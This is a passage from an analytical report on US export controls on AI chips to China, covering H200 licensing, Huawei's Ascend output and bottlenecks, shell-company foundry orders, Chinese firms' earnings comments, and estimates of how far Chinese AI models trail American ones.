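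If the Chinese buyer rents out its chips, the seller must verify that the buyer will not pass models trained on them to anyone the application didn't name, unless BIS agrees. This would be very hard for BIS to check, because a company can copy a model's weights in minutes. The laboratory test is much easier to enforce. The laboratory must be American and have no stake in the sale, and it may test a sample from each batch. But the test shows only that the chips are no more powerful than the seller stated.

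According to Mondaq, the 25 per cent import tariff applies to chips in two narrow performance ranges, which include the H200 and the MI325X. Chips for American data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses are exempt, so the tariff falls mainly on chips that are re-exported.

### Why approvals did not become deliveries

Between December 2025 and May 2026, sellers asked to send 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS approved 879,868, about a quarter. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published the figures in November. Mathur (2026) reported in *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* that Nvidia had permission to sell 75,000 H200s each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and that AMD had similar approvals for subsidiaries of ByteDance and Tencent. The US Department of War lists Alibaba and Tencent as Chinese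 military companies. The January rule bars sales to military users, so BIS evidently doesn't consider a company a military user just because it is on that list.

If all the approved chips had been H200s, they would have supplied about 880,000 H100-equivalents, roughly Huawei's production for 2026. But the disclosure marked the orders as "not shipped". At a hearing in mid-2026, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told the same committee that shipments had begun but were "very few", as Shepardson and Freifeld reported for Reuters.

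Sales then picked up in the quarter from August to October. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips in China, having assumed no revenue from data-centre processors there that quarter. If each chip cost $30,000, that would be about 80,000 chips.

Two people told Reuters in November that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved their import in bulk, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. That number is hard to reconcile with the $2.4 billion in sales. If that money had paid for 600,000 H200s, each would have cost $4,000, a small fraction of the normal price. Nvidia may not yet have counted many of the chips as sold, middlemen may have bought some of them elsewhere, or the sources may be wrong. The sales figure is safer to rely on because Nvidia reported it to investors.

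CNA also reported that several large Chinese internet companies had each received about 10,000 H200s, and that small quantities had travelled through intermediaries and indirect routes. If some of those chips were licensed, the user named in BIS's files may no longer have them.

Beijing was cautious from the start. In December 2025 Chinese officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent to ask how many H200s they wanted. The officials were considering import limits tied to purchases of Chinese chips, according to a report by The Information cited in Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. By July 2026 officials were reportedly telling companies that they could buy a limited number of H200s for training models, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in all, and should run finished models on Chinese chips where possible. This division makes sense for a government that wants both good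 models and a domestic chip industry, because Chinese chips are least suited to training.

The shortage has pushed up prices. By the end of October, a dealer in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan, about $900,000, for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weak enough to comply with the export rules.

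On 17 November Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper chips, such as the H200, to China. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* notes that Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. Beijing's import limits would be enough to explain it, since Nvidia had little to gain from sending more chips to pile up in Hong Kong. But political pressure in Washington probably played some part too. The halt came within days of Jensen Huang's resignation and the new BIS rule, and The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* reports that Nvidia created a board committee on national security and export controls the same day.

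### What Huawei can make

Huawei makes most of China's AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will produce 1.5 million of its Ascend processors, up from 800,000 in 2025, and Nvidia will produce 5.9 million chips. The gap in computing power is much wider because Ascend chips are far less powerful than Nvidia's.

H100-equivalents are based on peak speed with 8-bit numbers, which for the H100 is 1,979 trillion operations per second. Huawei's current model, the Ascend 950, reaches about 1,000 trillion, so it counts as about half an H100. The older 910C doesn't handle 8-bit numbers directly, so it is rated by its 16-bit speed instead and counts as about three-quarters of an H100. Multiplying these fractions by the number of chips gives the totals in the last column.

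| Chip | Memory | Estimated 2026 output | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 379,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign high-bandwidth memory, stockpiled or smuggled | 430,000 | 327,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 | 121,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| Total | | 1,500,000 | 867,000 |

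Epoch AI's median estimate for Huawei is 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's output is therefore just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, or 6 per cent at the top of the estimated range. The split between chip models is uncertain, especially the smuggled part, which Epoch AI inferred from unexplained jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors and calls highly speculative.

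In September 2026, Huawei said that customers had installed more than 1,000 "super-nodes" of 910C chips, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). If each has 384 chips, the size Huawei introduced in 2025, they contain at least 384,000 chips. This rough figure is compatible with Epoch AI's estimate that Huawei made about 610,000 of these chips by the end of 2025.

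Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960DT, should arrive in the first quarter of 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, it will be twice as fast as the 950 on 8-bit numbers. That is about as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. But its memory bandwidth will be 9.6 terabytes per second, compared with 8 for Nvidia's B300.

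Other Chinese companies, including Cambricon, Biren, Baidu and Alibaba, also design AI chips. In September Alibaba's chief executive called its new Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*. That is the company's own assessment, and it doesn't show how many of the chips Alibaba can make. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI chip production, measured by computing power, at about 80 per cent. At that share, all the Chinese makers together would produce around 1.1 million H100-equivalents in 2026, still less than 5 per cent of Nvidia's output.

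Epoch AI's percentages compare what two companies produce in a year, whereas those in the Institute for Progress forecast cover all the chips Chinese companies can use, including rented chips, smuggled ones and those bought in earlier years. The Institute's figures imply that Chinese companies would have about 6 million H100-equivalents from sources other than renting by the end of 2027, up from about 3.6 million in 2026. That increase is more than twice Epoch AI's figure for all Chinese production in 2026. The Institute therefore seems to have expected Chinese factories to expand quickly or imports to stay high, and it made its forecast before Nvidia stopped shipping.

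### Where production gets stuck

SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, makes most of Huawei's new processors. Printing the smallest transistors requires advanced lithography machines, which use light to draw circuits on silicon. US export controls keep these machines out of China, so SMIC uses older ones and exposes each layer several times, which is slower and more expensive. Its best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its Rubin chips. Epoch AI doesn't expect China to have its own advanced machines until after 2030.

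SMIC also has to throw away more of what it makes. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Blablová and Rahman (2025) put its yield, the share of chips that work, below 50 per cent, compared with 90 per cent at TSMC. Large chips suffer most, because a bigger piece of silicon is more likely to contain a defect. Suppose, as Epoch AI does in an example, that 70 per cent of phone chips with an area of 137 square millimetres work. With defects spread evenly, the share that works at any other area A is

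yield = 0.7^(A ÷ 137)

The 910C has two pieces of processor silicon, or dies, of about 665 square millimetres each. By this formula, only 18 per cent of such dies would work. The Ascend 950's dies are about 400 square millimetres, and 35 per cent of them would work. These are not SMIC's actual yields, but they explain why Huawei would make its newer chip smaller.

High-bandwidth memory is currently the tightest limit on Chinese AI chip production. Chinese companies stockpiled about 13 million foreign stacks of it before American controls took effect at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its share in 2026. After that, Huawei will depend mostly on CXMT, China's largest memory maker, which has only begun to produce it in volume. With Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei could have built only 240,000 chips in 2026, with about 0.5 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's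 output. CXMT is expanding fast, from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to an expected 100,000 in 2028. Even so, Epoch AI thinks Huawei would then make only about 1 million H100-equivalents a year, 1 per cent of what Nvidia would make.

The two headline figures, under 4 per cent in 2026 and about 1 per cent in 2028, count different chips, so they are not a forecast that Huawei will fall back. The 2026 figure includes every Ascend chip, while the 2028 figure includes only those with Chinese high-bandwidth memory. It leaves out any successor to the 950PR, which uses slower memory and accounts for half of Huawei's chips this year. Epoch AI sees no sign that Huawei plans to keep making chips with slower memory, but the specifications for the Ascend 960PR, due in late 2027, suggest that it might, since its memory is only a quarter as fast as the 960DT's. If Huawei made 750,000 960PRs in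 2028, its output would rise to nearly 2 per cent of Nvidia's.

The memory shortage also limits what Huawei gains from faster chips. Each 960DT carries 288 gigabytes of memory, three times as much as the version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects Huawei to ship in 2026, but is only twice as fast. Huawei would therefore get a third less computing power from the same supply of memory, unless it sold a version of the 960DT with less memory.

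Packaging is one of China's strengths, because its companies have assembled chips for foreign customers for decades, and Huawei is relying on it heavily. Huawei promises that the Ascend 970, planned for 2028, will have four times the performance of the Ascend 950, but SMIC can increase transistor density by only about 20 per cent between the two. Most of the gain has to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. If one part fails in assembly, Huawei may lose the whole package, including the scarce memory.

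Finished chips still need software that spreads work across thousands of them. Nvidia has developed its system, CUDA, for nearly twenty years, and developers describe Huawei's equivalent, CANN, as unstable and poorly documented. Blablová and Rahman report that in DeepSeek's tests, a 910C delivered about 60 per cent of an H100's performance, or 80 per cent of the 910C's theoretical maximum. That is respectable for a single chip, but large groups of Huawei chips have done worse. DeepSeek tried to train a model on them but could not complete a training run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia.

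H100-equivalents ignore software and memory. They overstate the performance of Huawei's chips when its software wastes much of their speed. They understate it for the stage of running a model that generates the answer, because that depends mainly on how fast the chip can read its memory. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output with Chinese memory would be 3.2 per cent of Nvidia's in 2028, about three times its share of computing power.

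The gap extends to completed data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

### Orders placed under another name

Huawei got around SMIC's limits for a time by having TSMC make its chips. US rules barred TSMC from knowingly doing this, but the orders came in other companies' names. Epoch AI says Huawei used Sophgo as a shell company to buy about $500 million of wafers in 2024. Investigators who took apart a Huawei processor found that its silicon matched what TSMC had made for Sophgo. TSMC stopped the shipments and reported the matter to the authorities. It maintains that it followed the rules.

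Blablová and Rahman cite an estimate that TSMC shipped more than 2 million Ascend dies to Huawei front companies. Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips needs two dies. If a fifth of the packages failed, as Epoch AI assumes, 2 million dies would make 800,000 chips, or about 600,000 H100-equivalents. That is close to Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. The dies would also be enough for nearly all the AI chips Huawei produced between late 2024 and the end of 2025, though some of its dies came from SMIC.

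A few false customers at one foundry may therefore have helped China as much as all the smuggled servers did. Few of the tracking proposals would have caught them. Fleet Intelligence monitors Nvidia's chips, and an inspector at a data centre in Johor would not detect a wafer sent from Taiwan to China. Once the dies have left the foundry, Huawei can package them in China with whatever memory it has. To prevent this, the foundry has to identify the real customer before it makes the chips, so the November rule's tighter checks on Chinese designers may matter more than the attention they have received suggests.

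High-bandwidth memory can also be smuggled, but it would take an enormous amount to bring Huawei's chip output close to Nvidia's. Epoch AI considered a scenario in which Huawei smuggled ten times as much of this memory in 2028 as Chinese makers could supply. That would cost more than $40 billion, and Huawei's output would still be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

### Do the controls help Huawei?

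Jensen Huang has long argued that American controls created his strongest Chinese competitor, Huawei. *Nvidia, AMD to restart AI chip sales to China* (Hawkins, 2025) reports that he called the controls a "failure" that fuelled Huawei's rise. In 2026 he said it would be "a horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek optimised its models for Huawei's chips, according to *Nvidia's Jensen Huang warns Huawei chips for DeepSeek AI models* (Feng). Huang was selling chips to China at the time, but his argument still deserves an answer. Part of the administration accepted it. When the Bureau of Industry and Security made H200 sales possible, Kessler said they would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem", according to the bureau.

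The reasoning is that customers who can't get Nvidia chips buy Huawei's, and Huawei spends the money on developing better chips. These customers would also find faults in Huawei's software. Demand has shifted. Nvidia's share of the Chinese market was about 90 per cent before the controls and, by Huang's account, 50 per cent in May 2025. Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025, according to *Escape Velocity*, a report by the analyst firm Futurum.

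Investment has grown too, though the reason is less clear. China has a new state venture fund of about $138 billion, which covers semiconductors, AI and quantum computing, according to King's College London's *Will China win the AI race*. Beijing had already named hardware as a weakness in its 2017 AI plan, five years before the first chip controls, so it would have spent a good deal anyway. Orders for packaging equipment are more specific evidence. Besi, a Dutch maker of chip-bonding machines, got 27 per cent of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45 per cent by the fourth quarter.

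However, revenue and chip counts are poor evidence of self-sufficiency when so much of the product is foreign. Huawei's growth in 2025 depended on silicon from TSMC and memory from Korea, and it owed more to the company's purchasing and stockpiling than to Chinese factories.

Supporters of the controls reply that equipment and memory, rather than demand, limit Huawei's output. The evidence for 2026 favours their view. Huawei said at its own conference in September that it could not make enough chips for the Chinese market, so more orders from Tencent would not have increased its output.

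The reply is weaker over several years, because profits can fund new factories. In an optimistic scenario from Epoch AI, China's production of high-bandwidth memory grows eighteenfold between the end of 2026 and the end of 2030, which would let Huawei make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That is many times Huawei's present output, but only 12 to 18 per cent of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

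Huawei also hopes to get around the limits on transistor size by stacking one layer of processor circuits on another, a method it calls LogicFolding and plans to use in Ascend chips from 2030. The export controls don't cover most of the machines for bonding two layers, so Huawei can buy them. It still has to make the method work on large, hot AI chips. Nvidia expects to stack its own, denser layers two years before Huawei does.

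Beijing's treatment of the H200 weakens Huang's argument. The United States approved hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, but China kept most of them out, largely to protect demand for its own. Washington can't take customers away from Huawei by offering licences if Beijing won't let the chips in. Huang's argument is strongest for software, because improving CANN depends more on having users than on having lithography machines, and American controls do push users towards it. Martin Lau, Tencent's president, drew the same lesson from the November rule, telling investors that Chinese companies would eventually have to rely on domestic chips, according to CNA.

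### Getting more from fewer chips

Developers short of chips can also use them more efficiently. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes two methods that Chinese companies have adopted. One is to process many users' requests in a large batch, so that a chip reads the model's weights from memory once for all of them. The other, disaggregated serving, runs the two stages of answering a question on different chips. Reading the question takes a lot of calculation, while writing the answer takes a lot of memory bandwidth. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage and the 950DT for the second, which lets it save its best memory for the 950DT.

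Software alone can greatly change how many users a chip can serve. SemiAnalysis ran a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips with two different programs for serving a model, at about 35 tokens (pieces of words) per second for each user. Each chip produced 1,920 tokens per second in total with one program and 9,228 with the other, nearly five times as many, according to Epoch AI. A company with 1,000 of these chips and the better program could serve about as many people as one with 4,800 and the worse program, so switching to the better program could free chips for training.

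Chinese developers might gain less, because the test used Nvidia hardware and a company that already had good software would have less to improve. American developers can also adopt the same methods, so efficiency helps a Chinese company build a good model more than it helps the company catch up with competitors that have more chips.

A developer can also save computing power through distillation, which means asking a stronger model a large number of questions and training its own model to imitate the answers. The stronger model's owner has already carried out the experiments and long training runs behind those answers. Washington has accused Chinese companies of distilling American models, according to The Korea Times, and China's embassy has rejected the charge against Moonshot.

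Export controls on chips do little to stop distillation (training a model on a stronger model's answers), because the developer collects the answers over the internet and may never use an American chip. The company that owns the stronger model is better placed to notice, since it can see which accounts send unusual numbers of questions. But the developer still needs chips to train on the answers, and many more to run its model if it becomes popular.

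## What company statements and model releases show about the effect on Chinese AI

Tencent and Alibaba both reported quarterly results in the week the November rule took effect. Both companies expected some harm from the rule, and both had just released new AI models. The results covered July to September and the models were finished before the rule, so for now the evidence of the rule's effect is mainly forecasts by the companies it restricts.

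### What the large companies told investors

On 18 November Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to CNA. He said every company now had less advanced computing power to work with, no matter when it had started leasing or building abroad, and Tencent's next model would probably take longer. But The Straits Times' *Tencent says new US chip curbs won't hurt cloud revenue* reports that James Mitchell, the chief strategy officer, expected no substantial loss in the cloud business, because it mostly runs finished models and Tencent's newer ones need only a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips.

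Lau was talking about training models and Mitchell about running them, so their statements are consistent. But the rule may also hurt part of the cloud business. Tencent's chief executive, Pony Ma, attributed the cloud unit's faster growth partly to renting out more chips, according to The Business Times' *Tencent Q3 revenue growth slows, cloud unit benefits from AI demand*. Lau said on the call that the rule could affect those rentals, ServerNews' *Tencent* reported.

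Lau sounded much more confident in May 2025, when he told investors that Tencent had enough high-end chips to train "a few more generations" of models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China’s Tencent boasts of 'strong stockpile' of AI GPUs*. Both that statement and his later one may have been true, because Tencent has trained several models since then and had come to rely on leases abroad, including the Oracle deal that fell through in November. Both statements also served Tencent's interests. Investors worried in 2025 that it would run out of chips, and by November 2026 it had just missed revenue forecasts and could use a rule that hurts every Chinese company as an excuse for a late model.

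Alibaba said on 19 November that the rule could affect some of its plans for data centres abroad and that it was still assessing the effects. *Alibaba-Aktie* (2026), a German article on the results, reports that managers expected the rule to affect next year's products. They forecast that cloud revenue would grow by 30 to 45 per cent in the next financial year, compared with 53 per cent in the latest quarter. Some slowdown is normal for a business growing that fast, and Alibaba didn't say how much of the expected slowdown was due to the rule.

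Alibaba's capital spending was 50.5 billion yuan ($7.6 billion), up 60 per cent from a year earlier but down from 67.7 billion yuan the quarter before. The quarter ended on 30 September, too early for the spending to be a response to the rule. Tencent's quarterly spending rose from 52.8 billion to 81.4 billion yuan, according to Reuters, though UA.News' *Tencent warns US chip restrictions may delay next AI model* gives 65.1 billion for the latest quarter, possibly because it uses a different accounting measure.

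Spending figures for the last quarter of 2026 will be the first to include any response, and they will be hard to interpret. Alibaba might spend less because it can't fill a data centre in Malaysia with Nvidia chips, or it might spend more because it needs more Chinese chips to do the same work.

ByteDance probably has the most to lose, but it is privately held and doesn't have to discuss the effects on earnings calls. According to a report by The Information, it bought more Nvidia chips in 2025 than any other Chinese company, and Chinese regulators then barred it from using them in new data centres. Asia Financial's *Nvidia’s Biggest Chinese Buyer Can No Longer Use Its Chips For AI*, which relays the report, adds that Beijing had told new data centres with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Beijing is therefore partly responsible for ByteDance's dependence on chips rented abroad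 and for the harm the company will suffer if it loses them.

### Start-ups and foreign users

Start-ups without data centres have fewer ways to adapt. On 12 November, a week before the rule took effect, some Chinese companies were asking foreign data centres to reserve chips for them, and smaller developers were considering doing the same, according to Khaleej Times' *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026). Any chips they reserved may help only until the licence deadline in February.

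They can also rent from Alibaba or Tencent inside China, where they compete with those companies' own model developers. Alibaba was rationing its chips a year before the rule. ServerNews reported that in November 2025 Alibaba gave lower priority to customers who only rented chips for simple jobs than to those who also bought its other cloud services.

Investors did not seem to expect start-ups to suffer more than the large companies. Shares in two listed developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, fell by at least 7 per cent on 12 November, and Alibaba's fell by as much as 7.1 per cent. Competition had hurt Z.ai's shares far more in July, when they fell 28 per cent in one day after a rival, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3.

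Moonshot itself has had too few chips for its customers since that release. Three days after launching K3, it stopped accepting new subscribers because demand had nearly reached the limit of its capacity, according to The Korea Times' *Kimi K3 developer suspends new subscriptions amid compute constraints* (2026). In October, after launching K3.1 Pro, it apologised for usage limits and gave subscribers back a quarter of their monthly allowance. It also changed the model's settings to shorten its answers, according to CNA's *Moonshot resets subscriber quotas after Kimi K3.1 Pro launch issues*.

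Both episodes came before the rule, so another round of limits this winter would not by itself show that the rule was working. The episodes do support an argument by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, that the controls still limit how many people a Chinese company can serve. He accepts that K3 cut the American lead to weeks, but expected that serving it to millions of users would cost Moonshot billions of dollars in chips and energy.

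The effect on users abroad depends largely on who runs the model. Many Chinese developers publish their models' weights, and a company in Ohio that runs such a model on its own servers will not notice the rule unless the next version is late. But a customer who uses the developer's own service depends on the developer's chips. Chinese companies serve many foreign customers from Southeast Asian data centres, according to *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times article published in The Irish Times.

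Tencent hopes to get around this by having other companies run the models behind WorkBuddy, its AI agent, for users abroad. WorkBuddy's 10 million users consume more than 100 trillion tokens a day. It is unclear whether BIS would treat this arrangement as giving Tencent access to the chips.

Chip rental prices are the most direct market evidence so far. Renting an Nvidia B300 for an hour cost $7.72 at the end of October and $7.19 in late November, 7 per cent less, according to The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. Ronit Jain, whose company Liquid Compute compiles the figures, said Asian data centres that had counted on Chinese customers were trying to sell their spare capacity to American customers. If so, the rule has begun to move computing power from Chinese users to American ones. But the price started falling in October, before the rule.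 Jain also benefits from attention to the market, because he is building an exchange for trading computing power.

### How far Chinese models trail American ones

Researchers often measure how far Chinese models trail American ones by counting the months since the best American model reached the best Chinese model's current score. The result depends heavily on which tests they use.

Epoch AI combines many tests into its Capabilities Index. It assumes that a model's score on a test depends on the model's capability C, the test's difficulty D, and a slope s for how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones:

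expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s × (C − D)))

Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI's capability index, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Epoch AI estimates the models' capabilities and the tests' difficulties together, which allows it to compare models that took different tests. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent on it.

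A blogger applied the same method to early test results for Kimi K3 and got a score of 155.5. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) places K3 between two American models released 4.4 and 5.3 months before it. K3 was only 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on another index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58 per cent of that index's weight, and coding is one of K3's strengths.

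Government testers have found longer lags than Artificial Analysis did. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated a lag of four to seven months for leading Chinese models with published weights, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

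| Source | Chinese models | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models since 2023 | 7 on average, range 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| UK AI Security Institute, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 |
| scaling01, Epoch AI's method, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| scaling01, Artificial Analysis index, July 2026 | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |

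These sources also disagree about the trend. CAISI found that the gap was widening, while Artificial Analysis's figures showed it holding steady, as The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* pointed out. CAISI has an interest in the result because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls. But it had a good reason to use private tests that developers could not prepare for, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse on them than DeepSeek's own report suggested.

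The gap also varies by skill. In a joint British and American test of hacking ability, K3 scored 32 per cent and the leading American models scored 76 per cent. K3 did not gain full control of its target in any of 41 tasks, whereas the American models did so in 20, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

Some widely quoted gaps are much smaller because they measure differences in test scores, not time. In October, Bloomberg Intelligence reported a 3 per cent gap on LiveBench, a public set of tests, where DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's model 83.4. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* says the gap had been 15 per cent earlier in the year. A two-point difference can still represent months of work when both models are near the top of the scale and only the hardest questions remain.

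A lag of roughly four to eight months therefore seems the best estimate for mid-2026, but the lag may have changed since. In July, scaling01 suspected that American developers were holding back finished models, including GPT-6. OpenAI has since released GPT-6, and Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba have also released new models.

### Which chips the models came from

There is little evidence about which chips each developer used, which makes it harder to connect these scores to the controls. For K3, the evidence includes the American claim about Nvidia chips in Thailand, which China's embassy rejected. Will DePue, the former OpenAI researcher, believes the latest models from Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Ant Group were made using Blackwell chips, according to Business Standard.

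Accounts of where DeepSeek got its chips are hard to reconcile. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that DeepSeek trained its models in China on Nvidia chips it had collected before the export bans. Blackwell chips came out after the controls began, so they can't have come from that collection. If DePue is right, DeepSeek must have found another source for its recent models. The dismantled data centres reported by The Information would be one, though Nvidia told the outlet that such smuggling "seems far-fetched", according to The Korea Times. DeepSeek plans to train its next major model, V5, mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027.

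Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max in the week the rule came out. It had said in September that Qwen 4 was in training, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba tops revenue estimates on AI cloud growth*, so much of the work on the model took place under the old rules. Fong reports in *Alibaba bets on T-Head chips as US closes remote AI compute loophole* that Alibaba is already training its next Qwen model on chips of its own design. That would be an important step if those chips handled most of the training, but Fong doesn't say what share they handle.

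### Isolating the effect of the controls

Even a precise measure of the gap would not show how much of it the controls caused. American developers were ahead before October 2022, so a large gap could have other causes. The controls may also have worked even if the gap is small, since Chinese models might have been better without them.

Several other things have changed at the same time. scaling01 found that leading Chinese developers had improved faster than American ones on the Artificial Analysis index since about August to October 2025. Distillation may explain some of this, but it is also easier to follow a leader who has shown what works. The two countries also differ in talent and money. Stanford University's AI Index, as summarised by Caixin Global (2026), ranks the United States ahead in investment and China ahead in research publications. The US government may also restrict the use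 of Chinese models in America, and their developers would then lose customers for reasons unrelated to chips.

Comparing Chinese companies with each other would avoid some of these problems. Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance relied on chips abroad, while DeepSeek reportedly trained its models in China. If the first three release their next models late and DeepSeek doesn't, the rule is a likely cause. Tencent was still promoting its Hy3 model with a free trial in July and had released Hy4 by mid-November, so a much longer wait for the next version would support Lau's forecast. DeepSeek's move to Huawei chips makes the comparison somewhat less reliable, since problems with those chips could also delay V5.

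Rental prices could provide earlier evidence. If an hour on a B300 becomes cheaper in Singapore and more expensive in China, the rule is probably keeping Chinese customers away from the foreign chips, since a worldwide shortage would raise both prices.

Any effect on test scores will take longer to appear. Existing rentals can continue until February, and a model takes months to train, so the first models built mostly under the new rule may not appear before the middle of 2027. On scaling01's trend from before the rule, a Chinese model should reach 161 on Epoch AI's index, the estimated score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, around 7 March 2027, or by 18 June at the late end of the range. If no Chinese model has reached that score by the summer, Chinese progress will have fallen below its earlier trend.

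A modest slowdown would be nearly impossible to detect this way. A rise from K3's 155.5 in July 2026 to 161 in March 2027 is a gain of about 8.5 points a year. If the rule slowed that by a fifth, Chinese models would be only 1.7 points lower after a year, while the uncertainty range for K3's score alone is more than 4 points wide. To detect the slowdown, researchers would need to see the same shortfall in several models from different companies.

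The licences BIS grants will affect all these comparisons. If it licenses most of the data centres that apply by February, Chinese companies may keep much of their rented computing power. Steady progress in 2027 would then be weak evidence that they can manage without that power.
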